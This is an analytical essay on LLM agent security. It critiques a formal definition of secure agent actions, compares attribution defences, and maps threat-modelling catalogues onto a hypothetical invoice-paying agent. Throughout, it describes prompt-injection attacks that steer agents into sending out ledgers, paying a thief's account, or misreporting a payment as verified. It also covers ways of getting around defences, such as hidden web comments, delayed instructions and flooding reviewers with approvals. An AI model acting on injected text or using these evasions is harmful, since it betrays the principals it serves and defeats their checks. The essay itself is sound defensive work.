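Abadi and colleagues' logic begins with statements that principals have already made. For an agent, someone must first find out which text led to an action and where that text came from. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) try to define security in these terms and argue that nobody can judge an action by its content alone. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), a later paper by most of the same authors, supports this with a check of all 45 attack tasks in two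 benchmarks. For every task, one author could construct a plausible situation in which a user would properly request the same action. For example, changing who receives a recurring payment is an attack in one benchmark, but a tenant does the same when the landlord's billing details change.

The framework therefore judges each action against an execution context, which contains:

- the user's prompt, p
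- the trajectory, Tr, which lists the agent's earlier actions and what it observed after each one
- the agent's memory, M
- the state of the environment, E
- the set of sources the system has authenticated, S_auth
- a permission graph, G, whose links, R, show which sources may access or influence which others

To judge the action, a checker also needs information that the context does not state. Siu and colleagues represent this information as oracles, ideal functions that specify what a checker must know, whether or not anyone can compute it. Instruction attribution, I, returns the inputs that acted as instructions for the action. Source attribution, L, returns the source of each input. The other three oracles concern goals. H_p extracts the objective from the prompt, H_Tr returns 1 if the trajectory serves that objective, and H_a returns 1 if the individual action does.

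An action is secure if it meets four conditions at once:

- Task alignment: the objective is one the agent may pursue, and H_Tr = 1.
- Action alignment: H_a = 1.
- Source authorisation: for every instruction behind the action, and every source s of that instruction, either s is in S_auth or H_a = 1.
- Data isolation: for every source s of the data in the tool call, and every destination d, the link from s to d is in R.

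In the command case, the agent's task is to process invoices. Emailing the ledger to a stranger does not serve that task, so H_a is 0 and the action fails. Data isolation should fail too, since nothing permits the ledger's contents to flow to an outside address.

### Why the source condition adds nothing

The third condition contains an exception: an instruction from an unauthenticated source is acceptable if the action serves the task. But the second condition already requires every action to serve the task. An action with H_a = 0 has therefore failed before anyone looks at its sources, and an action with H_a = 1 meets the third condition whatever its sources are. In logical notation, if A stands for "the action serves the task" and U for "every source of an instruction is authenticated", the two conditions together are

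A and (U or A) = A

U has dropped out of the definition. As printed, the definition classifies each action the same way with or without source authorisation, and applying it doesn't require identifying which text acted as an instruction.

This contradicts an example in the same paper. A user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients for dinner, the recipe page contains the words "use payment method ending in 9876", and the assistant uses that card. Siu and colleagues say that H_Tr and H_a are both 1, because the assistant is still buying dinner and a purchase needs a payment method. They call the action a violation because only the user should choose the card. But the action meets the first three conditions under their formula.

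Data isolation might still block it, although Siu and colleagues do not make that argument. If the graph had no link from the recipe page to the shop, the card number could not go from one to the other, but neither could the list of ingredients, and the assistant could not do its job. The company running it could treat the shopping basket and the payment settings as separate destinations and link the recipe page only to the basket. That would work, but whoever wrote the graph would have had to decide in advance that a recipe page may determine which ingredients are bought but not which card is used.

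One could also defend the formula by making H_a stricter, so that it returns 0 when the wrong party chose the card. H_a would then have to check who was entitled to choose, which is the purpose of source authorisation. Siu and colleagues define H_a as testing only whether an action contributes to an objective. Zhou and Zhang make the same distinction about Task Shield, a defence that checks whether each tool call contributes to the user's task. They say this tests relevance and does not independently grant authority.

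The account-number case has the same structure as the card example. Paying an approved invoice serves the manager's task, and the account number comes from an invoice, as many legitimate details do. The formula allows the payment to the thief unless the isolation graph treats account numbers separately.

If the email is genuine, the opposite error is possible. The formula takes the objective from one user's prompt, here the manager's request to pay the week's approved invoices, so a check against that objective could reject the director's order to hold one of them, even though the director is authenticated. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not fully cover an agent that acts for several principals.

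### Letting a recipe decide some things

The obvious repair is to delete the exception and require every instruction to come from an authenticated source. Siu and colleagues move in this direction in their later paper. They treat acting on a command from an unauthorised source as a violation even if the action serves the current objective, so the card example counts as one.

But Siu and colleagues included the exception for users who say "follow this recipe". A stranger wrote the recipe, and the user wants the agent to follow its instruction to bake at 350°F. If every instruction needs an authenticated source, the agent cannot set the oven. Authenticating the website would solve this, but it would also make the site an authorised source for the choice of card.

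A better repair treats an action as a set of choices, one for the tool and one for each argument, and asks who may make each choice. The source condition would become:

To establish who authorised an action, we have to check every source that decided each choice in it. Each source must either be entitled to make that choice or have been allowed to make it by someone entitled to delegate it. If the choice was delegated, the value chosen must also be within the limits set by whoever delegated it.

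The recipe may then determine the oven temperature but not the card. An invoice may determine the amount, up to the limit a person has approved, but not the account. The table compares the three versions, assuming that the isolation condition holds in every row and that a stated amount counts as an instruction.

| What the outside text decides | Formula as printed | Authenticated sources only | Choice by choice |
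|---|---|---|---|
| Oven temperature in a recipe | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Payment card named in a recipe | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Amount on an approved invoice | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Thief's account number on an invoice | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| Emailing the ledger to a stranger | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The drawback is that someone has to establish what "follow this recipe" authorises. It surely covers the temperature and probably the ingredients. It might cover a bottle of wine that the recipe suggests, and it probably doesn't cover the £90 pan that the author recommends. A model could infer the limits that the user left unstated, but then a model's interpretation grants authority again. This is still an improvement, because an attacker who controls the recipe does not control the user's request, and the model can set the limits before it opens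 the page. The agent could instead ask the user, or a company could write down the limits in advance for common tasks such as paying invoices.

Sometimes a user lets a file decide everything the agent does. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Complete the to-do list in this file". An attacker who can edit the file can make the agent do anything by adding an item, and the choice-by-choice rule would permit it because the user set no limits. The paper excludes such requests from what its defence tries to prevent, and contrasts them with a request to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may legitimately decide between Alice and Bob, but an email to Carol would exceed the limits the user set.

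People can also disagree about what a text may decide, even when they have a written rule. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses choice-by-choice labels like these to study agents. In one example, an agent has to email a contract to Alice, and its memory still contains an old address for her. The old address is irrelevant to whether the agent should send an email, but it competes with the correct address for the recipient field. Three outside annotators with doctorate-level training used a guide to label 2,400 pairs of a text and a choice. Their agreement on the four possible labels was 67%, and their consensus matched the researchers' own labels 79% of the time. Some of the disagreement was about whether a text competed with the right answer, rather than whether it had authority. Still, the tasks were short and had clear goals,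 and the researchers had removed ambiguous requests.

### Finding the text that caused an action

The repaired condition is meaningful only if someone can find out which text determined each choice. Software can help with source attribution by labelling each piece of data with its origin. Instruction attribution is harder. Siu and colleagues define an instruction as an input that caused the action, and list identifying such inputs as an unsolved problem.

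The most direct method is to remove a text and see what changes. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, score each text X in the context C by its effect on the probability of the proposed action Y:

Δ(X) = log P(Y given C) − log P(Y given C without X)

Suppose the accounts agent has a 0.8 probability of proposing to email the ledger to an outsider. Without the manager's request the probability would be 0.7, and without the invoice it would be 0.01. CausalArmor scores each text by dividing the original probability by the probability without that text and taking the natural logarithm, which gives 0.13 for the manager's request and 4.38 for the invoice. It then divides each score by the length of the action and, by default, intervenes when an outside text scores higher than the user's request. To intervene, it has another model remove the instructions from that text, deletes the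 reasoning the agent produced after reading it, and lets the agent choose again. The probabilities are unavailable for many commercial models, so a smaller open model estimates them.

CausalArmor reduced successful attacks to almost zero on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark. On DoomArena, a harder benchmark where attackers could read the conversation and adapt, attacks against Gemini-3-Pro succeeded 88.87% of the time without the defence and 3.65% with it. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 73.57% to 70.96%.

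Removing one text at a time gives misleading scores when several texts have the same effect. If a thief puts the new account number in both an invoice and a covering email, the agent may be just as likely to use it if either one is removed. Both texts then score zero, although together they determined where the money went. Kim and colleagues recognise that attackers could exploit this by spreading their influence over several texts.

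Joint causes create a different problem. Suppose an email says that the supplier's next invoice will carry new bank details, and the invoice then supplies them. If the agent needs both texts before it will use the new details, removing either one stops the payment, so the removal test credits each with the whole effect. *TracLLM* (2025) also considers the opposite test, giving the model each text on its own. That test would recognise the redundant pair but could miss the joint pair, since neither text is enough alone.

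Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team, handle both situations. They average a text's effect over every possible combination of the other texts, so two redundant copies would each receive half the credit. This is hard to compute for many texts, because eight texts have 256 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's attention weights, averaging the highest weights within each text. Attention spreads out when several texts support the same output, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on random selections of texts and averages the results. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, 95% of the texts it picked out were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious texts. Both figures were 80% for TracLLM, which took over 100 seconds per case, compared with about 10 for AttnTrace.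 However, AttnTrace is for investigations after an attack and assumes that someone already knows the output was bad.

A correct action can also hide a dangerous influence. In the contract example, Alice's old address may have no visible effect while a trusted directory supplies her current one, but the model may use the old address if the directory lookup fails. Liao and colleagues tested for this by removing a piece of valid evidence from each task. In 2.4% of comparisons, the model was right with all the evidence, wrong without the valid piece, and right again when the researchers also removed the unauthorised texts. They chose the tasks to stress the models, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

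In another test, they kept a statement's words and position the same and changed only the label marking its source as trusted or untrusted. When the statement competed with the right answer, changing the label changed the model's action in 5.4% of cases. A competing statement labelled untrusted still lowered the model's support for the right answer about half as much as one labelled trusted.

### Influence is not permission

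AttriGuard, a defence by He and colleagues, tries to separate the influence of facts from the influence of commands. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, another model rewrites the outside text to weaken its commands, and the agent's model then chooses again. For example, an order to send a report becomes a neutral description of that request. If the same call appears again, it goes ahead. If the second attempt uses the same tool with different arguments, a further model judges whether the call fits the user's request. The rewriting has to be the same whatever call the agent proposes, because removing only the words that caused a particular call would require already knowing which words those were.

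He and colleagues report that no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard, which lowered performance by about 3% and used twice the usual number of tokens. When attackers knew the defence and could refine their attacks, they succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini-2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% under other defences. But the thief's invoice would probably pass, because the rewriting deliberately keeps facts such as account numbers, and the second attempt would likely use the same one.

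*AgentSentry* (2026), another defence that re-runs the agent after tools return text, notes that the same action may properly continue the user's task or result from outside interference. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested whether measures of influence can distinguish the two cases. In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version the user gives Alice's account number, and in another the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. The transfer is identical and equally authorised in both versions, but in a third the money goes to Mallory.

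Ahad and colleagues built 24 sets of cases like this and scored them with their own reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure. Moving a needed value from the user's request to the tool made the authorised action look more like an attack in all 24 sets, with both scoring models. The average shift was 1.18 with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma, compared with 0.53 and 0.46 when the action was made unauthorised but still relied on the tool. The measure responded to attacks, but more strongly to an ordinary lookup. With the threshold set so that no authorised action raised an alarm, it caught 25% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

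AttriGuard did no better at separating the two kinds of action in these cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference within the margin of error. Its final judge was stricter with unauthorised calls than with authorised ones, but more of the unauthorised calls had passed before reaching the judge because the second attempt matched the first.

The researchers constructed these cases to isolate one variable, so the percentages do not predict how often a working system would fail. They also ran complete agents on 14 tasks that were more natural, with conflicting instructions in the outside text. The unauthorised outcome they were watching for occurred in 24.3% of runs without AttriGuard and 2.9% with it. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually went on to do what the user had asked. But in all nine runs where it blocked an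 authorised call, the user did not get the result they had authorised.

Even a perfect measure of influence would not be enough to establish who authorised an action. In the account-number case, it would show that the payee's number came from the invoice, but it would show the same for an honest supplier whose invoice printed the number already on file. To tell whether the agent had authority to use the number, the company also needs its list of who may change suppliers' bank details and a record of whether one of them did.

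## What do standard threat-modelling methods find, and what do they miss?

Ideally, a company would decide who may change a supplier's bank details, and what enforces that decision, before it switched on an agent. Engineers usually work through such questions by building a threat model. The best-known method is STRIDE, named after the initials of the six categories into which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg sorted threats at Microsoft in 1999. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) still recommends STRIDE for agents, alongside newer catalogues of attacks on AI systems.

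### A threat model for the accounts agent

The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram. It shows external entities (people and systems outside the software), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and data flows (arrows for data moving between the others). Dashed lines mark trust boundaries, the places where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees. Written out as a list, the diagram for the accounts agent looks like this:

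1. Suppliers and other outsiders send email to the accounts mailbox.
2. The finance director sends email to the same mailbox.
3. The accounts manager types requests to the harness and records approvals in the accounts system.
4. The harness fetches emails, ledger entries and suppliers' details.
5. The harness sends all of this to the model as its context.
6. The model sends back tool calls.
7. The harness runs the calls through the email and payment tools, using the agent's credentials.

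Flow 1 crosses a trust boundary between the internet and the company. Flows 5 and 6 cross another if a different company hosts the model, and flow 7 crosses one wherever the tools connect to an outside bank or mail server.

The analyst then takes the elements one at a time and checks each against the categories that apply to it:

| Category | Meaning | Elements to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | pretending to be someone or something else | external entities, processes |
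| Tampering | changing data or code without permission | processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | external entities, processes, logs |
| Information disclosure | exposing data to people who may not see it | processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | making a system unavailable | processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | doing more than one has permission to do | processes |

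A full analysis of even this small system would run to dozens of entries. These are some of the most important:

| Element | Category | Threat | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Spoofing | An impostor emails an order in the director's name | Authenticate senders |
| Accounts manager | Repudiation | The manager denies having approved a payment | Keep a signed record of approvals |
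| Suppliers' email | Tampering | Someone alters an invoice on its way to the company | Sign messages |
| Suppliers' bank details | Tampering | An intruder replaces an account number on file | Restrict and log changes |
| Ledger | Information disclosure | An intruder copies it | Restrict access |
| Harness | Spoofing | A thief calls the payment service with the agent's stolen credential | Use short-lived credentials |
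| Harness | Repudiation | A payment goes out and no log shows who requested it | Log requests, calls and results |
| Harness | Denial of service | Thousands of fake invoices swamp the agent | Limit volume |
| Email tool | Tampering | A malicious update copies messages to an outsider | Review updates before installing them |
| Model | Elevation of privilege | A line in an invoice gets the model to send out the ledger | Reduce the agent's permissions |

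### Threats that STRIDE finds

Most of these threats would exist without a language model, and STRIDE handles them well. Someone who steals the agent's credential can call the payment service directly, however well the model interprets its inputs. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly, work only for one task and one service, and never enter the model's context.

Credentials can also leak from one agent to another. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. During a handoff, the token reaches an agent that should have fewer privileges, and an attacker then gets that agent to make a private repository public. An analyst who drew both agents could examine the arrow between them and ask whether the token should ever travel along it.

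Tampered tools are similar. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes a poisoned email tool that sends the message the agent asked for but silently adds the attacker as a blind-copy recipient. It cites a real case involving a tool for the email service Postmark. The attack works without the model misreading anything, and a company can defend against such tools much as it defends against other malicious software.

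The repudiation category prompts analysts to ask what the logs contain, which is useful to ask about agents. OpenAI advises companies to record at least the principal who started the work, the agent, the task, the tool's action and destination, any approvals, and the result. MITRE advises logging the model's inputs and outputs, intermediate steps, tool use and the agent's identity, but does not mention the principal. A company that kept only what MITRE lists would have the manager's request among the inputs, but not necessarily a record that it came from the manager.

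### Where the diagram runs out

The command case is harder because the diagram has no notation for what happens to trust between the model's inputs and its outputs. The analyst can mark the invoice as untrusted when it crosses the boundary into the company. But the invoice then enters the model together with the director's emails and the manager's request (flow 5), and a single stream of tool calls comes out (flow 6).

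When one process in conventional software handles both trusted and untrusted input, an analyst divides it until a trust boundary can run between the parts. For example, one part might store the notes on an invoice, another look up the supplier, and a third make the payment. An analyst can't divide a language model into a part that reads suppliers' text and a part that follows the manager's instructions, so the boundary has to run through a single process.

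The analyst could accurately treat every tool call as untrusted, but an approved payment would then get the same label as the theft of the ledger. OpenAI suggests tracing the path from low-trust text to a harmful action, then finding an independent boundary that limits the effect. In the command case, the boundary might be an email service rule that stops the ledger from leaving the company. This is good advice, and an analyst can follow it on an ordinary data-flow diagram. Such a boundary limits what a misreading can do, but it doesn't establish whose instruction the agent was carrying out.

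The spoofing category covers only some of these attacks. Spoofing means pretending to be another party, and the usual defence is authentication. In the command case, a supplier can send the invoice from its own address and under its own name. Authentication succeeds, but the attack still works because the model treats the supplier's sentence as something the company wants (the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured). The category does cover an impostor who emails as the finance director. In the account-number case, it covers a thief who forges the supplier's address, but not one who has broken into the supplier's real mailbox.

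Analysts would probably classify the command case as elevation of privilege, because a supplier has caused an action that no supplier is allowed to take. That category describes the result but not the cause. When an ordinary program lets someone exceed their permissions, the cause is usually a missing check, which a programmer can add. Here the agent already has the permissions it uses, so no check is missing. Reducing those permissions limits the damage, but an agent that checks invoices needs access to the ledger.

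No STRIDE category fits the vague-request case, because STRIDE classifies what attackers do. Repudiation comes closest. Suppose the agent pays a disputed invoice and the manager denies having authorised the payment. A log would normally settle the matter by proving what the manager said. Here it can't, because the manager agrees that they said "clear the backlog" and disputes only whether that covered the invoice.

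OpenAI gives another example without an attacker, in which an invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. Even if the company permits both the vendor and the amount, the renewal falls outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. An analyst who looked only for attackers, or only for actions that exceed a permission, would miss this problem.

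### What the newer catalogues add

Several organisations now publish lists of AI-specific threats, which analysts can use to fill in the table above or as a separate checklist. OWASP (2025), a non-profit best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications, worked with more than 100 experts on its Top 10 for Agentic Applications.

The first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, covers the command case almost exactly. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) illustrates it with EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In Sotiropoulos's account, an attacker sends the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it uses the victim's permissions to collect earlier emails and attachments and send them out.

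Most examples in the Identity and Privilege Abuse entry involve credentials that reach the wrong agent, although its name suggests that it covers attribution of authority. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a summary of the entry, warns of an "attribution gap" when an agent has no distinct identity. Closing that gap would let the company establish that the accounts agent made a payment, but not whose instruction the agent was following.

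Sotiropoulos gives a payment fraud as an example of Human–Agent Trust Exploitation. A Copilot assistant checks a supplier payment, but a false entry in the agent's memory influences the check. The assistant reports that the payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and a finance worker approves it. In the account-number case, the person may make no mistake, because nobody asks them to approve the account.

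The list partly covers vague requests under Tool Misuse and Exploitation. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* includes ambiguous prompts among its causes. Sotiropoulos's example is a tool that accepts commands such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker gets the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them. Without the attacker, the example would be close to "clear the backlog", since somebody still has to decide what counts as old. Another entry, Rogue Agents, includes agents that go wrong on their own. But an agent given a vague request may work as its developers intended and still pay more invoices than the manager meant it to.

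MITRE organises *ATLAS* by the steps of an attack, which helps an analyst place defences. The release of July 2026 has sixteen tactics, each a goal that an attacker might have, such as gaining access or stealing data. Under these it lists techniques. The command case becomes a chain of four:

- Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which gets the text into the company. MITRE specifically mentions malicious instructions in invoices.
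- Indirect LLM Prompt Injection, in which the model reads the text and follows it.
- AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which the attacker makes use of the agent's tools.
- Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, in which an ordinary tool, such as email, carries the data out.

A defence at any of these steps can stop the theft. MITRE (2026) used the same approach to investigate OpenClaw, mapping attacks on the agent and looking for techniques that attackers repeatedly relied on. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), AI Agent Tool Invocation was previously called LLM Plugin Compromise. The new name is more accurate for the command case, where the email tool has not been compromised and carries out the agent's request.

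*ATLAS* also handles the account-number case better than a list limited to planted instructions. Its AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning entry covers false information as well as commands, and its Impersonation entry includes attackers who pose as executives or vendors. But all sixteen tactics describe an attacker's goals, so the catalogue does not cover the vague-request case.

A catalogue of attacks lists ways in which an agent might act without authority, so an analyst using it has little reason to look for the opposite mistake, in which the agent disregards someone who has authority. MITRE's recommended defences illustrate this gap. One is to instruct the model to treat outside content as untrusted data, not as authoritative. An agent that followed this strictly would fail the genuine-email case. Another is to restrict tools, or require the user's confirmation, once untrusted data enters the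 context. Confirmation would work better, provided the question reached the manager before the payment went out.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published Ken Huang's MAESTRO in February 2025. MAESTRO divides agent systems into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents and users. Analysts look for threats within each layer and then for threats that cross layers. Threats in the ecosystem layer include impersonation of agents, manipulation of their goals, misuse of tools and repudiation. Looking across layers helps with the command case, because the attack starts in the data and ends in a tool. But because the layers group components by function, they do not separate a supplier's text from the director's when both arrive through the same mailbox.

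NIST, the US standards agency, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning called AI 100-2. The 2025 edition classifies attacks partly by what the attacker can control. Indirect prompt injection requires resource control, the ability to change something the model will read. Analysts can therefore ask who can write to each source, but the answer does not establish who has authority. The thief and the finance director can both put text in the accounts mailbox, so they have the same capability under this classification.

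None of these organisations wrote its catalogue around the four cases, so the table gives the closest match in each:

| Case | OWASP agentic list | ATLAS | MAESTRO | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Agent Goal Hijack | Indirect injection, then theft through a tool | Goal manipulation and tool misuse | Indirect injection that breaches privacy |
| Account number | Tool Misuse, or Human–Agent Trust Exploitation | Tool data poisoning and impersonation | Data poisoning | Attack on integrity through a controlled resource |
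| Genuine email | Covers an impostor only | Covers an impostor only | Covers an impostor only | Covers an impostor only |
| Vague request | Tool Misuse, in part | No match | Goal misalignment, in part | No match |

A category helps only if analysts apply it correctly. Riccardo Scandariato, Kim Wuyts and Wouter Joosen tested STRIDE by having 57 master's students analyse a system with it. The students listed few incorrect threats but missed many real ones. They were not professional analysts, and the system contained no agent, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a long table of threats is complete. A similar experiment could give several groups the accounts agent's diagram, assign each group a different catalogue, and count how many people in each group noticed the account number.

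### Limiting combinations of access

Some engineers try to make attribution matter less by limiting an agent's access, so that it can't do serious harm on a stranger's instructions even if it mistakes the stranger for its user.

In June 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, described a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can get text to an agent with all three may be able to make it fetch private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. The accounts agent has all three, since it can read the ledger, receives suppliers' emails and can send email.

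The trifecta concerns stolen data. If the company took away the agent's access to everything private, the agent could still pay a thief.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the idea to cover harmful actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these properties in any one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
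- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state (for example, by making a payment) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three in one session should not act on its own. It needs at least a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, an agent can browse the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

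The accounts agent has all three properties, and each way of removing one has a cost:

- Without A, the agent would read email only from trusted senders. It could not process invoices from new suppliers. If the company counted its regular suppliers as trusted, a thief who had taken over a supplier's mailbox would get through.
- Without B, the agent could not check invoices against the ledger or use the payment system, so it could not do its job.
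- Without C, a person would have to confirm every payment and every email to an outsider.

Confirmation is the most practical choice, and Meta's example of a travel assistant uses it for bookings and deposits. It would stop the command case if the person noticed the ledger in the outgoing email. It would fail in the account-number case if the confirmation screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount, because the manager would approve the thief's invoice. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and Evoke Security (2025) objects that the approach "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". MITRE describes a technique in which attackers add to that burden by flooding an agent's reviewers with trivial actions that need approval.

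Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every overlap of two properties "Safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do damage even without private data. For example, an agent that reads suggestions from the public and edits a company's website could publish whatever a stranger wrote. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta is more cautious in its own text, where it says that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail.

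Counting properties within a session can also miss instructions that take effect later. Some controls block tools only while untrustworthy text is in the current turn of a conversation. MITRE describes attackers who get around these controls with instructions to wait for the user's next request. An agent with a long-term memory could carry such instructions into a session that seems to have no untrustworthy inputs. The analyst therefore has to count the memory as an untrustworthy input unless the company knows who wrote its contents.

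The rule also cannot express who may decide what. Suppose the company removes A by admitting email only from its own staff. The finance director can then stop a payment, as the genuine-email case requires, but so can anyone in marketing. Meta suggests filtering an agent's sources by author, which would show who wrote each message but not what that person may decide. The rule also permits the vague-request case, because the manager's words are trustworthy, but the agent can still misjudge their scope. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

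### Questions to add to a threat model

OpenAI comes closest to asking about authority directly. It says a request for access should show who or what is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits, and how another system can verify all this. An analyst can ask similar questions while designing the system. For each choice that matters in an action, the analyst should ask who may direct it, through which channel, and what checks that.

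The channel needs its own column because the same person may have authority in one place and not in another. A manager can approve a payment by clicking in the accounts system, but the manager's name at the bottom of an email should not approve one. Several people can also share a channel, so listing "the finance chat" does not specify who may direct a payment. In MITRE's example of an agent in a Slack chat, one participant's malicious message can affect how the agent later treats the others.

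The company has to supply the answers, since they depend on how it wants to run its accounts. One reasonable set would be:

| Choice | Who may direct it | Through which channel | What checks that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to pay an invoice | Manager or director | Approval in the accounts system | The payment service looks up the approval |
| The amount | The supplier, up to the approved sum | The invoice | The payment service compares the two figures |
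| The account to pay | Manager or director | Suppliers' details on file | The payment service uses the account on file, whatever number the agent supplies |
| Whether the ledger may leave the company | Director | A release recorded in the accounts system | The email service blocks the ledger unless it finds a release |
| Whether to hold a payment | Manager or director | A request to the agent or an authenticated email | The mail system checks the sender, but only the model decides what the email means |
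| What "clear the backlog" includes | Manager | The request to the agent | Only the model |

The first four rows deal with the command and account-number cases without relying on the model to recognise an attack. To implement them, the company has to change the payment and email services, which currently accept whatever the agent sends.

In the last two rows, the outcome still depends on the model's interpretation, so the analyst has to consider how much harm a mistake could do. If the agent holds the wrong payment, the manager can usually release it the next day. If it interprets clearing the backlog to include closing old entries, a supplier may go unpaid for months before anyone notices. The company might therefore let the agent hold payments based on its own interpretation, but require it to show the manager a list of entries before closing any.

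## Can permissions stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately holds?

Rules that keep the ledger inside the company, or fix which account gets paid, are permission checks. Such checks have a long-known weakness when one program acts for several people. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with "a nearly true story".

### Hardy's compiler

The story takes place around 1977 at Tymshare, which rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler to write debugging output to. The compiler also kept a record of which language features people used, in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To let the compiler write to that file, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory. The billing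 records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory.

One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler can't refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse to write anywhere in SYSX either, because somebody with a right to that directory may want output in it. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL by name, but somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy points out that the debugging code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when they added the licence.

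Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Users lent it their permissions by running it, and Tymshare gave it the licence. The compiler was supposed to use the licence for statistics and the user's permissions for debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two. Some programs soon needed more than two, and things other than files also needed protecting.

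Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, define a deputy as a program that must manage authority from several sources. It is a confused deputy if someone manipulates it into misusing that authority. They also define ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. Their analogy is a door that opens automatically for anyone authorised, so nobody chooses a key. The compiler's licence was ambient. The compiler asked for a file by name, without choosing which authority to use, and the operating system allowed the request because the licence covered it.

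### References that carry permission

Most systems store permissions in access-control lists, each of which records who may use a particular resource, like a column of Lampson's access matrix. Such a list could not have protected the billing file from the compiler, because the compiler had permission to write there. The operating system combined the file name supplied by the user with the compiler's permission, without checking that both came from the same party.

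A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for that file and so can't give one to the compiler. Learning the file's name no longer helps, because the compiler doesn't open files by name.

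Miller and colleagues warn that removing ambient authority does not guarantee that a program will avoid becoming a confused deputy. A program with several capabilities has to keep track of what each one is for, and if it tries each in turn until one works, it can still use the wrong one.

### How far an agent resembles the compiler

The comparison with an agent holds in some respects and fails in others:

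| | Hardy's compiler | The accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where its authority comes from | The user and Tymshare | The manager's request and the company's credentials |
| Who designates the resource | The user, in a field reserved for a file name | The model, after reading requests, invoices and emails together |
| Whether it knows whose purpose it is serving | Yes, because separate code writes the statistics and the debugging output | Only if the model interprets its context correctly |
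| Whether an outsider can supply a capability | Yes, by passing one for their own file | Not through an ordinary email, which carries only text |

The third row matters most. Hardy's compiler could identify which job it was doing and lacked only a way to express which job that was. Developers can give an agent a separate capability for each job, but the model may misidentify the job it is doing.

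Suppose the company gives the agent one capability for writing to the company's auditor and another for replying to the supplier who sent an invoice. The manager asks the agent to send the ledger to the auditor. The invoice contains an instruction to send the ledger to the supplier, and the model attaches it to the reply. The agent has then sent the ledger to the wrong party using a capability it legitimately holds.

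Capabilities are more useful in the account-number case. If the payment tool accepted only references to accounts on file, a thief could not create a reference by printing digits on an invoice. The model might still choose the wrong supplier's reference, but it could not pay an account that was not on file.

Some writers use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an agent with permissions that its logged-in user lacks. The security company Quarkslab built a medical assistant with a tool that fetched any patient's record by number. A patient logged in as number 1 could get another patient's record by asking for it. Adding a sentence to the system prompt stopped the direct request, but a hidden comment in a web page got around it. The lasting fix was to have the tool compare the requested number with the logged-in patient's, or take the number from the login instead of from the model.

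That repair works because only one person's permissions matter and ordinary software can identify that person. It would not protect the ledger, because the accounts manager is logged in and is allowed to read it. A check on the manager's permissions would therefore succeed even when the agent was following a supplier's instruction.

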